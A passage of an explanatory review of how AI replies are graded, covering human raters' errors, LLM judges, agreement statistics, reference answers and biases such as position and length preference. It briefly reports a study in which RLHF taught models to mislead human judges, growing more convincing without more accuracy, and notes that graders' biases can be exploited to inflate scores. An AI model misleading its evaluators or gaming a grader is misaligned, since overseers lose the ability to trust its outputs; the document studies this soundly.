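Readers who can't tell a model's text from a person's may still be able to judge quality, since the two texts may be equally good. The reasons they gave are stronger evidence of a problem. In a sample of 150 explanations, readers commented on form, such as spelling and tone, nearly twice as often as on content, and they cited the same features as signs of both human and machine writing. Clark and colleagues then tried three kinds of brief training on another 1,170 people. Practice examples worked best, but accuracy reached only 55%. Current models write much better than GPT-3,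 so a reader who looks mainly for clumsy language is even less likely to notice their mistakes.

### Mistakes that sound convincing

A confident tone can bias many graders in the same direction. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, had five models write summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. Hidden instructions made some replies cautious and others authoritative. Separate groups of crowd workers rated the quality of 1,500 replies, marked the errors in them and rated how assertive they were. To estimate the true error rates, the researchers checked 300 replies for each type of error.

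The workers missed many factual errors, especially in assertive replies. They marked more errors in cautious replies than in ordinary ones, while Hosking and colleagues found fewer in the cautious replies. Ratings of assertiveness and quality had a correlation of 0.68, but this doesn't show which influenced the other. The researchers acknowledge that their own marks aren't strictly unbiased either.

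Measuring agreement among the workers wouldn't have exposed this bias. In an earlier experiment with 900 replies, workers agreed fairly well about factual errors, with an AC1 of 0.64. The researchers also planted some replies that belonged to a different request. Workers correctly marked these as irrelevant but also reported more factual errors in them, even though answering the wrong question doesn't make a statement false. Their poor general impression of these replies probably influenced their other verdicts.

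If people reward confident mistakes, a model trained on their approval may learn to make more of them. Wen and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They gave people three to ten minutes to judge whether a model had answered a reading question or written a program correctly. Training made the model more convincing but not more accurate. The share of wrong answers that people accepted rose by about 24 percentage points for the reading questions and 18 for the programs.

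The models in both studies are now old, and people with more time might have caught more of the mistakes. But the incentive remains, because graders can reward only the accuracy they can check.

### Three examiners and one answer

Experts with a detailed rubric can notice the same fault and still give very different grades. Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues (2026), in *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners*, studied this with essays for the Thai bar examination. Three trained examiners wrote three questions and a reference answer for each. The candidates were 42 law students and practitioners and eight language models, and the examiners didn't know that models were taking part. All three examiners independently graded the same 15 answers. Language models also graded them, using the same questions, reference answers and official grading regulation.

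One question concerned a company that had replaced its directors, although the official gazette had not yet published the change. Two of the former directors ordered 20 refrigerators in the company's name and kept them. The company still has to pay, because Section 1023/1 of the Civil and Commercial Code protects a seller who acted in good faith. One candidate reached this conclusion and discussed good faith, but didn't cite Section 1023/1. The regulation sets these scores for an answer with the right conclusion:

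| Quality of the reasoning | Permitted score | Grades for this answer |
|---|---|---|
| Unusable | 0–1 | Examiner A: 1 |
| Somewhat acceptable | 2–5 | |
| Acceptable | 5–6 | Claude 4.6 Opus: 5.5; Gemini 3.1 Pro: 6; GPT-5.4 Pro: 5.5 |
| Good | 7–8 | Examiner B: 7; Examiner C: 8 |
| Very good | 9–10 | |

All six graders accepted the conclusion and noticed the missing citation, but the regulation has no rule for a correct answer that omits a decisive citation. Examiner A treated the omission as invalidating the reasoning, while B and C gave credit for the argument about good faith. More care or legal training wouldn't resolve this disagreement. The usual pass mark for the three questions together is 15 out of 30, so a difference of six or seven marks could decide whether a candidate passes.

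The examiners split the same way on two other answers to this question. A gave them 1 and 2, while B and C gave them between 6 and 7. Across all 15 answers, alpha was 0.36 for the examiners and 0.77 for the three models. Without the three disputed answers, alpha was 0.73 for the examiners and 0.79 for the models, so the examiners were nearly as consistent as the models on the other 12. The sample is very small, and the 95% interval for the examiners' alpha of 0.36 runs from −0.09 to 0.71.

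The models' similar grades show that they applied the regulation in much the same way, but not that 5.5 is the correct grade. Models that learned from similar text may share habits, so their three grades are weaker evidence than three independent opinions. Some of the agreement also came from the reference answers, since the models' alpha fell to 0.47 when the researchers withheld them.

The examiners' average for this answer is 5.3, close to the models' grades, but none of the examiners chose the category it falls in, so it would also be a mistake to treat the models' grades as a compromise that reflects both views.

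When Akarajaradwong and colleagues expanded the test to 26 models, almost none scored the three disputed answers as A did. Twenty-two gave them an average of at least 5, close to B and C, and three gave averages between 4.5 and 4.9. Only GPT-5.4 Nano, at 2.3, came near A's average of 1.3, and even it gave the answer in the table 5.5. Someone who chooses a model grader because it agrees with the examiners' average will therefore tend to get B and C's reading, and may never learn of A's.

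Three examiners are too few to show which reading is more common among Thai examiners. The researchers deliberately didn't let them compare standards beforehand. Discussion might have produced agreement, as it often did for the English teachers, but the examiners would have reached it by creating a rule for how to score answers with missing citations.

### When more than one grade is correct

Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, argue that several ratings of the same item can be correct, which they call rating indeterminacy. It arises when the criteria have several valid interpretations, so that even a single grader may consider more than one rating reasonable. Researchers usually make each grader choose one rating and then combine the choices into a gold label, which hides the other ratings they considered reasonable.

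Suppose 100 people must say whether an explanation of the road map is complete, but nobody has told them whether it must show that three roads are too few. Here are two groups that would produce the same result, if people who find both answers reasonable split evenly between them:

| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Find only "yes" reasonable | 60 | 20 |
| Find only "no" reasonable | 40 | 0 |
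| Find either answer reasonable | 0 | 80 |
| Choose "yes" when they must pick one | 60 | 60 |
| Would accept "yes" | 60 | 100 |
| Would accept "no" | 40 | 80 |

If f is the share of undecided people who choose "yes", then:

share choosing "yes" = share accepting only "yes" + f × share accepting either

For the second group, this is 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.6. Both groups split 60 to 40, so recruiting more people wouldn't reveal that one group is deeply divided and the other would be content with "yes".

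An earlier version of the paper, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, treats forced choice, where graders must pick a single rating, as a source of variation separate from mistakes and real differences of interpretation. Possible remedies are to let graders select every rating they find reasonable, or to add a "maybe" option for cases where both "yes" and "no" are reasonable. In the researchers' simulations, one rating per item on an unambiguous question was as useful for choosing a model grader as three forced-choice ratings per item on an ambiguous one.

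If several ratings of an answer are correct, its gold label has to be a set of acceptable ratings or a record of how many people accept each one. For the disputed Thai answer, the set would include 1, 7 and 8. Grades can still be mistaken. All three examiners gave another answer 9, so a 2 for that answer would almost certainly be a mistake. An examiner who gave the disputed answer 1 because they had overlooked a paragraph would also be mistaken, even though A had a defensible reason for the same grade. Researchers need the graders' reasons as well as their scores to tell a mistaken grade from a defensible one.

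Some decisions still require a single label, because a candidate must either pass or fail. Someone with authority then has to choose an interpretation. Similarly, Guerdan and colleagues regard the share of graders who must object before a toxicity filter blocks a reply as a policy decision. The final label records the chosen policy, so it isn't evidence that the other interpretation was wrong.

### Graders who use language models

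Human graders may also use a language model to produce their grades. Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023), in *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, estimated that 33% to 46% of the Mechanical Turk workers in their test used a language model to write summaries. A follow-up, *Prevalence and Prevention of Large Language Model Use in Crowd Work*, estimated about 30%. Asking workers not to use models and making it harder, for example by blocking copy and paste, cut this by about half. Workers may use models less when they only have to click a score, but models have become much more capable and widely used since 2023.

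Graders who secretly use a model can make human grades look more reliable than they are. If a third of graders independently copy the same model's verdicts, both graders will be copying it in about one pair in nine. These pairs will usually agree, whether or not the model is right. The problem is worse when researchers use the grades to test a model grader, because they are then partly comparing models with each other. If Examiner A had copied a grade from one of the three models in the table, the dispute over the missing citation would have been much harder to see.

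Common quality checks may not detect graders who use a language model to do their grading. A model can easily recognise a reply that belongs to a different request, and it can also write convincing reasons for a grade. Researchers can supervise the grading or question graders about their decisions, but both cost more.

Graders can also use a model openly, for example by having it point out possible factual errors in a confident reply and then checking each one. If they record a grade before and after seeing the model's suggestions, researchers can measure how much the suggestions changed the grade.

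## How model graders work and how often they agree with people

Researchers use model graders mainly because human judgment is slow and expensive. For one early test, researchers paid people, mostly graduate students, $20 to judge 20 questions. A benchmark may need thousands of judgments for each new model. A model grader can work without a reference answer, but its judgments depend heavily on what else it is given.

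### From prompt to verdict

Suppose a tester wants a model to grade an explanation of the shortest routes on the road map. The grader's prompt contains the user's question with the map, the explanation, criteria such as accuracy and clarity, and instructions for formatting the verdict so that a program can find it.

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) describes the basic formats for model grading. In single-answer grading, the model writes a short assessment and then a score from 1 to 10 in double brackets. In a paired comparison, it ends with a letter showing whether it prefers the first reply, prefers the second or calls a tie. The prompt can include a reference answer in either format.

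Comparing replies in pairs can reveal small differences between them, but the number of comparisons per question grows quickly, from 15 for 6 models to 435 for 30. Scoring each reply on its own takes only one judgment per reply, but the scores may shift when the tester switches graders. Graders often favour a reply because of its position, so Zheng and colleagues ran each comparison in both orders and counted a win only if the same reply won both times.

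When GPT-4 compared two assistants' conversations, it sometimes lost track of who had written what if the researchers showed it the two turns in separate prompts. In one case, a user asked for five ideas for presenting famous artworks to children, and then for a plan based on the second idea. One assistant correctly planned an activity around its own second idea, a Dalí painting, but GPT-4 marked it down because the other assistant's second idea had been the Mona Lisa. Putting both full conversations in one prompt greatly reduced such errors.

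The written assessment lets a reader check which rule the grader applied. In the Thai bar examination study by Akarajaradwong and colleagues, for example, the model graders named the category of the official regulation they had used. But the assessment is itself a model's explanation, so it may not accurately describe how the grader reached the score.

### G-Eval's weighted score

Single scores are often too coarse to separate replies. Liu, Iter and colleagues (2023), in *G-EVAL*, noticed that one number, such as 3 on a five-point scale, tends to dominate, and that models usually give whole numbers even when the prompt asks for decimals, so many replies tie.

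In their method, the tester describes the task and one criterion, such as coherence. The model writes its own list of evaluation steps, and then uses them to fill in a form with a score. The final score is an average of the possible scores, weighted by how likely the model is to give each one:

score = Σ p(sᵢ) × sᵢ

Here sᵢ is a possible score and p(sᵢ) is its probability. GPT-4 didn't reveal its probabilities at the time, so the researchers estimated them by asking for the score 20 times. Two explanations of the road map might get these results:

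| Explanation | Times scored 3 | Times scored 4 | Times scored 5 | Weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starts from the bottleneck at D | 2 | 12 | 6 | 4.20 |
| Counts outward from A | 7 | 12 | 1 | 3.70 |

For the first explanation, the calculation is 0.10 × 3 + 0.60 × 4 + 0.30 × 5 = 4.20. The most common score is 4 for both explanations, so only the weighted score separates them. The weighted score can hide disagreement, since ten scores of 3 and ten of 5 have the same average as twenty scores of 4.

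G-Eval with GPT-4 had an average Spearman correlation of 0.514 with human ratings of news summaries, compared with 0.474 for the best earlier measure and 0.165 for ROUGE-L. On dialogue replies, its correlation was 0.588, compared with 0.259 for BLEU-4. The weighting made little difference with GPT-4, which had a correlation of 0.502 on the summaries without it. It helped more with GPT-3.5, raising the correlation from 0.346 to 0.401.

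Later graders still gave coarse scores. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) tested 12 graders on replies to 5,000 prompts, without reference answers. The graders' scores changed from run to run and bunched near the top of the scale, because most replies look strong when a grader sees each one on its own.

### GPT-4 and people on MT-Bench

The study by Zheng and colleagues did the most to establish models as graders. Their benchmark, MT-Bench, has 80 two-turn questions, ten in each of eight categories, including writing, mathematics and roleplay. In one question, the model has to write a travel blog post about Hawaii, then rewrite it so that every sentence starts with the letter A. Six models answered all the questions, and 58 people cast about 3,000 votes on which of two answers was better.

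Agreement is the chance that two graders give the same verdict on a randomly chosen question. For the first turn, the results were:

| Verdicts compared | Ties included | Ties left out |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 and one person | 66% | 85% |
| Two people | 63% | 81% |
| One person and the majority of people | 81% | 90% |

The abstract's figure of over 80% comes from the right-hand column. Leaving out ties raises agreement partly because only two verdicts remain, so random guessing would agree 50% of the time instead of 33%. Leaving them out also removes the hardest cases. Of the 1,343 comparisons between GPT-4 and a person, 859 remained without the ties. The percentages imply that GPT-4 and the person agreed in about 730 of those 859 (85%), but in only about 156 of the 484 that involved a tie, or roughly a third. The 85% excludes cases in which GPT-4 changed its verdict when the answers swapped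 places, because these were counted as ties.

GPT-4 agreed with people slightly more often than they agreed with one another, but this doesn't mean it is a better judge than a person. Suppose three people vote A, A and B. Only one of the three pairs of people agrees, but a grader that votes A agrees with two of the three people. Zheng and colleagues point out that no grader can agree with individual people more often than the majority does. The bottom row is therefore the approximate maximum, and GPT-4 was 15 points below it with ties included and 5 points below without them.

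The figures also depend on which models the benchmark compares. With ties excluded, agreement between GPT-4 and people rose from about 70% for closely matched models to nearly 100% for very unequal ones. The six models ranged from LLaMA-13B, which often failed to follow instructions, to GPT-4, so many of the choices were easy. A developer choosing between two similar versions of a model will probably see agreement closer to 70%.

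When someone disagreed with GPT-4, the researchers showed them its assessment. People called it reasonable in 75% of cases and were willing to change their vote in 34%. This suggests that some of the disagreement came from human oversights. But the researchers checked only disagreements, so they couldn't find mistakes that people shared with GPT-4.

### Criteria written by physicians

A rubric can replace one overall verdict with several narrower ones. HealthBench, released by OpenAI in 2025, pairs conversations about health with criteria physicians wrote for judging the replies. A model grader decides whether a reply meets each criterion. On the road map, a rubric might give five points for listing both shortest routes and three for showing that three roads are too few, and subtract four for inventing a road. A reply that lists both routes but doesn't show that three roads are too few would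 score five of the eight available points, or 63%. If it also invented a road from B to C, it would score one point.

To test such a grader, researchers compare its decisions on individual criteria with those of physicians. Like percentage agreement, simple accuracy can look high just because most verdicts are the same. *LiveMedBench* (2026), a later medical benchmark, follows HealthBench in using macro F1, which gives both verdicts equal weight:

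macro F1 = (F1 for "met" + F1 for "not met") / 2

The two graders from the first section agreed on 80 passes and 4 failures out of 100 replies. Their F1 is 0.91 for passes and 0.33 for failures, so their macro F1 is 0.62, despite 84% agreement. In *LiveMedBench*, two physicians and the model grader rated 50 randomly chosen cases. The macro F1 between the physicians shows how hard the criteria are to apply, and is the baseline for judging the grader's agreement with physicians.

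A good rubric can make the choice of grader almost irrelevant. In *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026), a leading model prepared a rubric once for each exam. Small, cheap graders using it gave the same scores as the most expensive ones, and differences between graders accounted for only 0.2% of the variation in scores. Without the rubric, scores rose and the graders agreed less with each other. But nearly all of the rubric's benefit came from the exam's official answer, so these results may not apply to requests without one.

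Close agreement among model graders is also weak evidence that they are right. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) examined 92 HealthBench decisions that a specialised grading model had got wrong. Three general language models gave the same wrong verdict 55.8% of the time, compared with the 27.5% expected if their errors were independent.

### When the grader can't solve the problem

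A model that can't answer a question correctly may not be able to tell whether someone else's answer is right. Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) tested this in *No Free Labels* with 160 new questions about business and finance and 40 questions on mathematics and reasoning from MT-Bench. They first had to correct the MT-Bench reference answers, which GPT-4 had written, because 15 of the 40 were wrong or inconsistent. One gave the area of a triangle as 0 instead of 3 because of a sign error.

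Six models answered the questions, and three analysts marked each of the 1,200 answers. Five of the models then acted as graders. In the paired test, a grader had to pick the correct answer from one correct and one incorrect answer. These are GPT-4o's kappas with the analysts, depending on which reference answer it saw:

| Reference answer | Questions GPT-4o had answered correctly | Questions GPT-4o had answered wrongly |
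|---|---|---|
| None | 0.51 | 0.28 |
| GPT-4o's own | 0.78 | 0.14 |
| Written by a person | 0.86 | 0.80 |

GPT-4o's own answer was a useful reference only when it was right. The fall from 0.28 to 0.14 is within the margin of error, but both figures are far below 0.80. Averaging over all the questions hides this problem, because using its own answers as references raised GPT-4o's overall kappa from 0.47 to 0.64. The questions in the last column were not simply too hard to grade, since GPT-4o graded them well when given a correct answer.

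The human-written references may look slightly better than they are, because the analysts saw them too. If a reference were wrong, the grader and the analysts could make the same mistake and still count as agreeing. Krumdick and colleagues reduced this risk by checking each new reference at least twice.

They also emphasise that a small model with a good reference can outperform a larger one that relies on its own answers. This was true when the graders marked one answer at a time. Qwen 2.5 7B had a kappa of 0.63 with human-written references, and GPT-4o had 0.52 with its own. In the paired test, GPT-4o did better, with 0.64 to Qwen's 0.56. GPT-4o's answers also worked about as well as human-written references on questions where people had confirmed that its answers were correct.

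Being able to solve a problem doesn't guarantee good grading either. Zheng and colleagues asked GPT-4 for the total cost of five books at $20, three at $30 and two at $45, and it correctly answered $280. But when it graded two wrong answers, $115 and $295, it copied the second into its working and declared it correct. On ten mathematics questions, with the answers to each judged in both orders, GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer 14 times out of 20. This fell to 6 when the researchers told it to solve the problem first, and to 3 when it solved the problem separately, without seeing the answers, and used that solution as a reference.

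JudgeBench, another benchmark from 2025, uses pairs of answers that a program can check, so its labels don't depend on what people prefer. According to Krumdick and colleagues, the models tested did very poorly, even with reference answers they had written themselves. Current models can solve many more problems, so they should be able to grade more of them. But researchers often most want to test the most advanced systems, and a grader may fail on the problems that distinguish those systems from one another.

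### One reference among many

A reference answer helps most when there is only one right answer. In October 2026, Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, gave the same grader different material to work with. One set of tests used factual questions with a single correct answer, and the other used sentences from news summaries. The table shows balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of faulty items that the grader flags and the share of sound ones that it leaves alone, so 0.5 is no better than guessing:

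| Extra material for the grader | Questions with one answer | News summaries |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.645 | 0.565 |
| Source text | 0.852 | 0.769 |
| Reference answer or summary | 0.919 | 0.552 |
| Both | 0.90 | 0.618 |

The 0.919 slightly overstates the benefit, because a correct answer to these questions largely repeats the reference and so is easy to accept. But the grader also caught more of the wrong answers with the reference (88%) than with the source text (85%).

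On the news summaries, the grader wrongly flagged 31% of sound sentences when it had only the article, and 70% when it also had a correct, human-written summary as a reference. Two good summaries of an article can select different facts, and the grader apparently treated facts missing from the reference as errors, even though the article supported them. Similarly, a grader with a reference that counts outward from A might reject a sound explanation that starts from the bottleneck at D. The result comes from one grader and one collection of summaries, but two repeat runs gave nearly the same figures.

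Using several graders doesn't solve this problem because, as *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) points out, graders who see only the reference all give low scores to correct answers that it omits. A better prompt may help. *BenGER* (2026), a benchmark of German legal reasoning, instructs its grader to treat the model solution as a reference, but to give comparable credit for defensible alternatives and not to penalise the same mistake twice when an early error affects later steps. *GPBAM* (Al Zubaer, Wendlinger and colleagues, 2026) reports a kappa of 0.60 between the *BenGER* grader and human markers.

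Giving a grader the source material is often safer than giving it a second answer. In one of Kumar and colleagues' examples, a user asked what it costs to add a second floor to a house, and the system replied that its documents didn't include that information. Given only this reply, a grader found nothing wrong in three attempts. Given the documents too, it found a price range per square foot. Using a stronger grader didn't make up for missing documents. On 1,100 factual claims, the worst of three graders scored 0.775 with the source, higher than the best scored without it (0.587), although the most expensive grader cost 10 to 17 times as much as the cheapest.

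### Graders that override the reference

A grader may also ignore the reference answer. In *Judging Against the Reference* (January 2026), Lee, Hwang and colleagues replaced correct references with wrong ones and told 13 graders to mark replies against the reference they were given. For example, if the reference for a question about a goalkeeper was changed from Gianluigi Buffon to Joyce John II, who isn't a footballer, the grader should pass a reply naming Joyce John II.

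On a set of science questions, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 98.5% with the original references to 49.8% with randomly swapped ones. This was no better than guessing, since half of the replies should have passed. Most of its errors were rejections of replies that matched the new reference. Across the graders, the drop nearly disappeared when the new reference agreed with the grader's own knowledge, so they could follow the instructions but gave that knowledge priority over the reference. Newer models did much better. GPT-5 lost at most 2.8 percentage points on any of the four datasets, and a version of Qwen3-30B trained to reason before answering scored 85.2% on the science questions, against 49.3% for the ordinary version.

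Overriding the reference is a fault when the reference is more recent than the grader's training, or when a test deliberately uses made-up facts. But it can also correct errors in a benchmark. When Krumdick and colleagues gave graders deliberately wrong references, a few graders detected the error and marked the answer correctly. Testers therefore have to decide which behaviour they want. They could have the grader report a suspected error in the reference separately from its verdict.

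Chalamalasetti and Vajjala (2026), in *LLM Judges Can Be Too Generous When There Is No Reference Answer*, tested graders in three languages and found that they tended to accept wrong answers when they had no reference answer. Adding a reference reversed up to 85% of their verdicts in some settings, and a sample of human judgments generally supported the changes.

Graders can also be too strict. When it wasn't shown the article, Kumar and colleagues' grader flagged 80% of the error-free sentences in news summaries. Its instructions listed kinds of error to look for, and the researchers counted an error if it appeared in any of three runs, both of which make false alarms more likely. Evaluators therefore have to measure the direction of the bias for each task. Chalamalasetti and Vajjala recommend testing a grader on a sample with reference answers before relying on it without them.

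### What agreement with people can certify

When the goal is to predict which reply people prefer, high agreement with human votes shows that a grader can stand in for people like the voters, on similar requests and replies. Human verdicts on whether a reply is correct contain errors, so they are only evidence of correctness.

For yes-or-no verdicts, the possible error has simple limits. Let p be the share of replies that people judge correctly, and d the share on which the grader disagrees with them. In each disagreement, exactly one of the two is right, so:

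p − d ≤ accuracy of the grader ≤ p + d

Suppose people judge 80% of replies correctly and the grader disagrees with them on 15%. The grader's accuracy could be anywhere from 65% to 95%. A perfect grader would agree with these people only 80% of the time, so a tester who chose the grader with the highest agreement would reject the perfect grader in favor of this one, which agrees with them 85% of the time because it shares some of their mistakes.

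When human grades vary widely, it is even harder to know what a model grader should match. Al Zubaer and colleagues cite a study in which many markers regraded the same law exams, and the harshest and most generous marks for an answer differed by an average of 6.47 points on an 18-point scale. Their benchmark therefore includes replies with known scores. Its three model graders gave full marks to the reference solutions, and zero to solutions for other cases and to replies that merely repeated the facts. This rules out some gross failures, but a text identical to the reference is easy to recognise, and most real answers fall between full marks and zero.

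Experts can learn more by re-examining individual verdicts, including some on which the grader and the original raters agreed.

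## Experiments that expose model graders' errors

A tester can look for a model grader's errors by changing one feature of its input and recording how the grade responds. This is a consistency test applied to the grader. Some changes should have no effect, while others should lower the grade. Suppose a grader gives 4 out of 5 to a correct explanation of the shortest routes on the road map:

| Change to the explanation | What the grade should do |
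|---|---|
| Add blank lines | Stay the same |
| Reword every sentence but keep the meaning | Stay the same |
| Replace "four roads" with "five roads" | Fall |
| Delete the route through C | Fall |

A grader that gave every explanation a 4 would pass the first two tests and fail the last two, so testers need both kinds of test. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) criticises earlier work on graders' biases for testing only edits that should not change the verdict.

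### The Judge Reliability Harness

Dev, Sloan and colleagues (2026), in *Judge Reliability Harness*, built software at the RAND Corporation that generates such tests. One language model rewrites each reply, another checks the result, and a person can accept, edit or reject it. They tested four graders, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on four benchmarks. Two of these, FORTRESS and HarmBench, mostly need yes-or-no verdicts about harmful replies, while PERSUADE needs a score from 1 to 6 for a school student's essay. The table shows how often the grades matched the expected ones, averaged over the four graders:

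| Change | FORTRESS | HarmBench | PERSUADE |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, the same text again | 83.3% | 68.2% | 37.5% |
| Layout (three kinds) | 72.5–82.5% | 50.0–61.7% | 35.0–52.5% |
| Rewording | 57.5% | 71.7% | 60.0% |
| Longer version, same content | 65.0% | 76.7% | 42.5% |
| Rewritten so that the verdict should reverse | 50.0% | 63.3% | Not tested |

The top row weakens Dev and colleagues' conclusion that layout changes do more damage than rewording. On unchanged essays, the graders matched the expected score only 37.5% of the time, so the low match rates after layout changes may have little to do with layout. On FORTRESS, rewording did more damage than layout changes. Each test also used only about 10 to 16 samples, so a single verdict can move one grader's result by up to ten percentage points.

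The bottom row is more worrying. When a model rewrote FORTRESS replies to reverse the correct verdict, the graders gave the new verdict only half the time. In the fourth benchmark, AgentHarm, graders read records of an AI agent's work. The researchers edited 16 records to include violations. Claude Opus 4.5 caught 11, while the other three graders caught 14 each. Claude correctly passed 15 of 16 records edited to follow the rules, so it mostly erred by being too lenient.

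### Position bias in four pairs

Position bias is a tendency to favour a reply because of where it appears in the prompt. Suppose models X and Y each explain the shortest routes on four maps, and a grader compares the two explanations of each map in both orders:

| Map | Winner when X comes first | Winner when Y comes first | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | X | X | Prefers X |
| 2 | Y | Y | Prefers Y |
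| 3 | X | Y | Prefers whichever comes first |
| 4 | Y | X | Prefers whichever comes second |

The explanations are the same in both orders, so a difference in quality can't account for a change of winner. The winner changed for two of the four maps, a flip rate of 50%. Another common measure is how far the first reply's share of wins is from one half:

position bias = |P(first reply wins) − 0.5|

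Here the errors on maps 3 and 4 cancel out, so the first reply won four of the eight comparisons and this measure of bias is 0. If the grader had favoured the first reply on map 4 too, the first reply would have won six, and the bias would have been 0.25 with the same flip rate. Both figures are therefore worth reporting.

Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 graders from nine developers in a study with about 541,000 judgments. On MT-Bench, position bias ranged from 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.192 for Qwen 3 8B, which means that one position won about 69% of Qwen's comparisons. Bias could differ greatly even between models from the same developer, as Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.125 to Pro's 0.002. The researchers turned off built-in reasoning in seven of the models, so those models might behave differently in ordinary use.

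The direction of position bias can also change from one task to another. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), GPT-4o-mini's majority verdict favoured the first reply on 21 of 29 questions. In *BayesJudge* (2026), the same model judged pairs of news summaries in both orders. It chose whichever summary came second both times for 273 pairs, and whichever came first both times for 27. A correction based on one task could therefore make the bias worse on another.

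The usual remedy is to run both orders and record a tie if the verdicts differ, as Zheng and colleagues did with GPT-4. By this rule, X and Y each win one map and tie on the other two. Neither gains from its position, but the method requires twice as many grading runs and doesn't show which explanation is better on maps 3 and 4. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that position bias is strongest when replies are close in quality, so ties will often occur in the comparisons a developer most wants to settle. Swapping the replies also misses other effects of order. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) finds that the order of the score options and criteria in a rubric can affect grades.

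### Pairs with no real difference

A model grader should declare a tie when it compares two identical replies. In *LLM Judges Have Dark Current*, Usami, Hara and colleagues (2026) call any preference between identical replies dark current, after the signal that a light sensor produces in darkness. In their main test, two Qwen models each compared 102 replies with exact copies of those replies, once with a neutral prompt and once with a strict one, and all 408 verdicts were ties.

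No errors in 102 comparisons still leaves room for a small error rate. The highest rate p that would produce this result at least 5% of the time satisfies:

(1 − p)¹⁰² = 0.05, so p ≈ 0.029

When the researchers repeated the test with other graders, gpt-oss-120b preferred one of two identical replies in 2 of 102 cases with the neutral prompt.

A grader that always called a tie would pass this test perfectly. Usami and colleagues therefore also paired each reply with one that the benchmark labels as worse, and showed each pair in both orders. These are the verdicts of the two Qwen models:

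| Grader and prompt | Correct | Tie | Wrong | Invalid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, neutral | 168 | 1 | 35 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, strict | 120 | 67 | 16 | 1 |
| Qwen3.6-35B, neutral | 178 | 3 | 23 | 0 |
| Qwen3.6-35B, strict | 162 | 14 | 28 | 0 |

With the strict prompt, Qwen2.5 made 19 fewer wrong choices but also 48 fewer correct ones. This might be worthwhile if a wrong choice has serious consequences and a person can settle the ties. For Qwen3.6, the strict prompt increased both ties and wrong choices.

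Identical replies may also be too easy a test of position bias. In a smaller experiment, three graders called a tie on all 40 pairs of identical ordinary text. They then compared 60 pairs of replies that differed in wording but met the same requirements. Llama-3.1-8B chose the same position in both orders for 58 of the 60. Qwen2.5-14B did so for 32, and for another 27 it preferred the same reply both times. Those 27 may not all be errors, because two replies can meet the same requirements and still differ in clarity.

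A grader can also be accurate on average but weak in one area. Another Qwen model, tested on 485 new items, never preferred an identical copy and chose the better reply 80% of the time with the strict prompt, but only 38% of the time on items that tested precise instruction following.

### Length bias

Length bias is a tendency to favour longer replies beyond any improvement in their content. A simple preference for longer replies doesn't prove bias, since they are often more complete. If the tester knows which reply is better, one way to separate the two is to compare the grader's accuracy on two sets of pairs, as *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) does for graders of answers about images:

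length bias = accuracy when the better reply is longer − accuracy when it is shorter

A grader that is right 90% of the time on the first set and 60% on the second has a length bias of 30 points. But the two sets may differ in other ways, so editing the replies gives more control. *Judging the Judges* (2026) pads some replies with filler and cuts content from others. A grader that judges only quality should prefer the complete reply to the shortened one, without favoring the padded version. A Llama model preferred the complete reply 88% of the time but had a bias of +0.44 towards padding. A Claude model came closer to the ideal, preferring the complete reply 96% of the time with a padding bias of −0.12.

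The effect of padding on scores depends on the kind of padding. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) tested 15 graders and found that obvious filler lowered scores, but several graders gave higher scores when the padding was a clause that sounded authoritative and added no information. In an explanation of the road map, such a clause might be "as the underlying structure of the network makes clear".

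Norman and colleagues found almost no length bias in their 21 graders. The correlation between the difference in length and the verdict was below 0.011 for each grader. They warn that the result covers only one prompt and one measure. A correlation across ordinary replies could also fail to reveal a preference for empty elaboration, for instance if the longer replies in the sample were slightly worse.

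The proposed remedy is to estimate the effect of length and subtract it:

apparent quality = quality + c × elaboration

Elaboration is 1 if a reply contains the extra clause and 0 otherwise, and c is the grader's reward for it. In the 15-grader study, this adjustment helped identify the best items when graders were biased but otherwise competent. The researchers assigned the extra clauses independently of quality, so they could separate the clause's effect on the score from the effect of quality. In ordinary data, longer replies may score higher because they are better, and the adjustment could then penalise a reply for being complete. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) suggests cutting all replies to a fixed length as one option, but this could remove the second route from a complete list.

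Developers who know a grader's biases can also exploit them deliberately, raising their scores without improving their models' replies.

### Replacing the grader

Better graders tend to be less biased. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) compared four sizes of Qwen3, from 1.7 to 32 billion parameters, and four successive releases of MiniMax's M2 model, using four datasets with 200 to 1,997 usable examples each. On LLMBar, a set of 419 deliberately tricky pairs, the flip rate fell from 32.0% for the smallest Qwen model to between 11.7% and 14.7% for the MiniMax models. Sensitivity to a fixed piece of padding fell from 0.547 to about 0.13. Across the eight graders, accuracy and flip rate had a correlation of −0.96, though this comes from one dataset and only two families of models.

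Upgrading a grader didn't reliably make it more accurate. Only the upgrade from 1.7 to 4 billion parameters gave a statistically reliable gain, and only on two of the four datasets. No grader was best on all four. If a system's score changes under a new grader, that grader may be more accurate, or it may just have different biases.

The researchers also had pairs of graders debate their verdicts, which raised accuracy by up to 32 points. But their software counted an unreadable first verdict as a vote for the first reply and didn't record how often this happened. Some of the apparent gain may therefore have come from the software reading the verdicts correctly after the debate.

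### Self-preference

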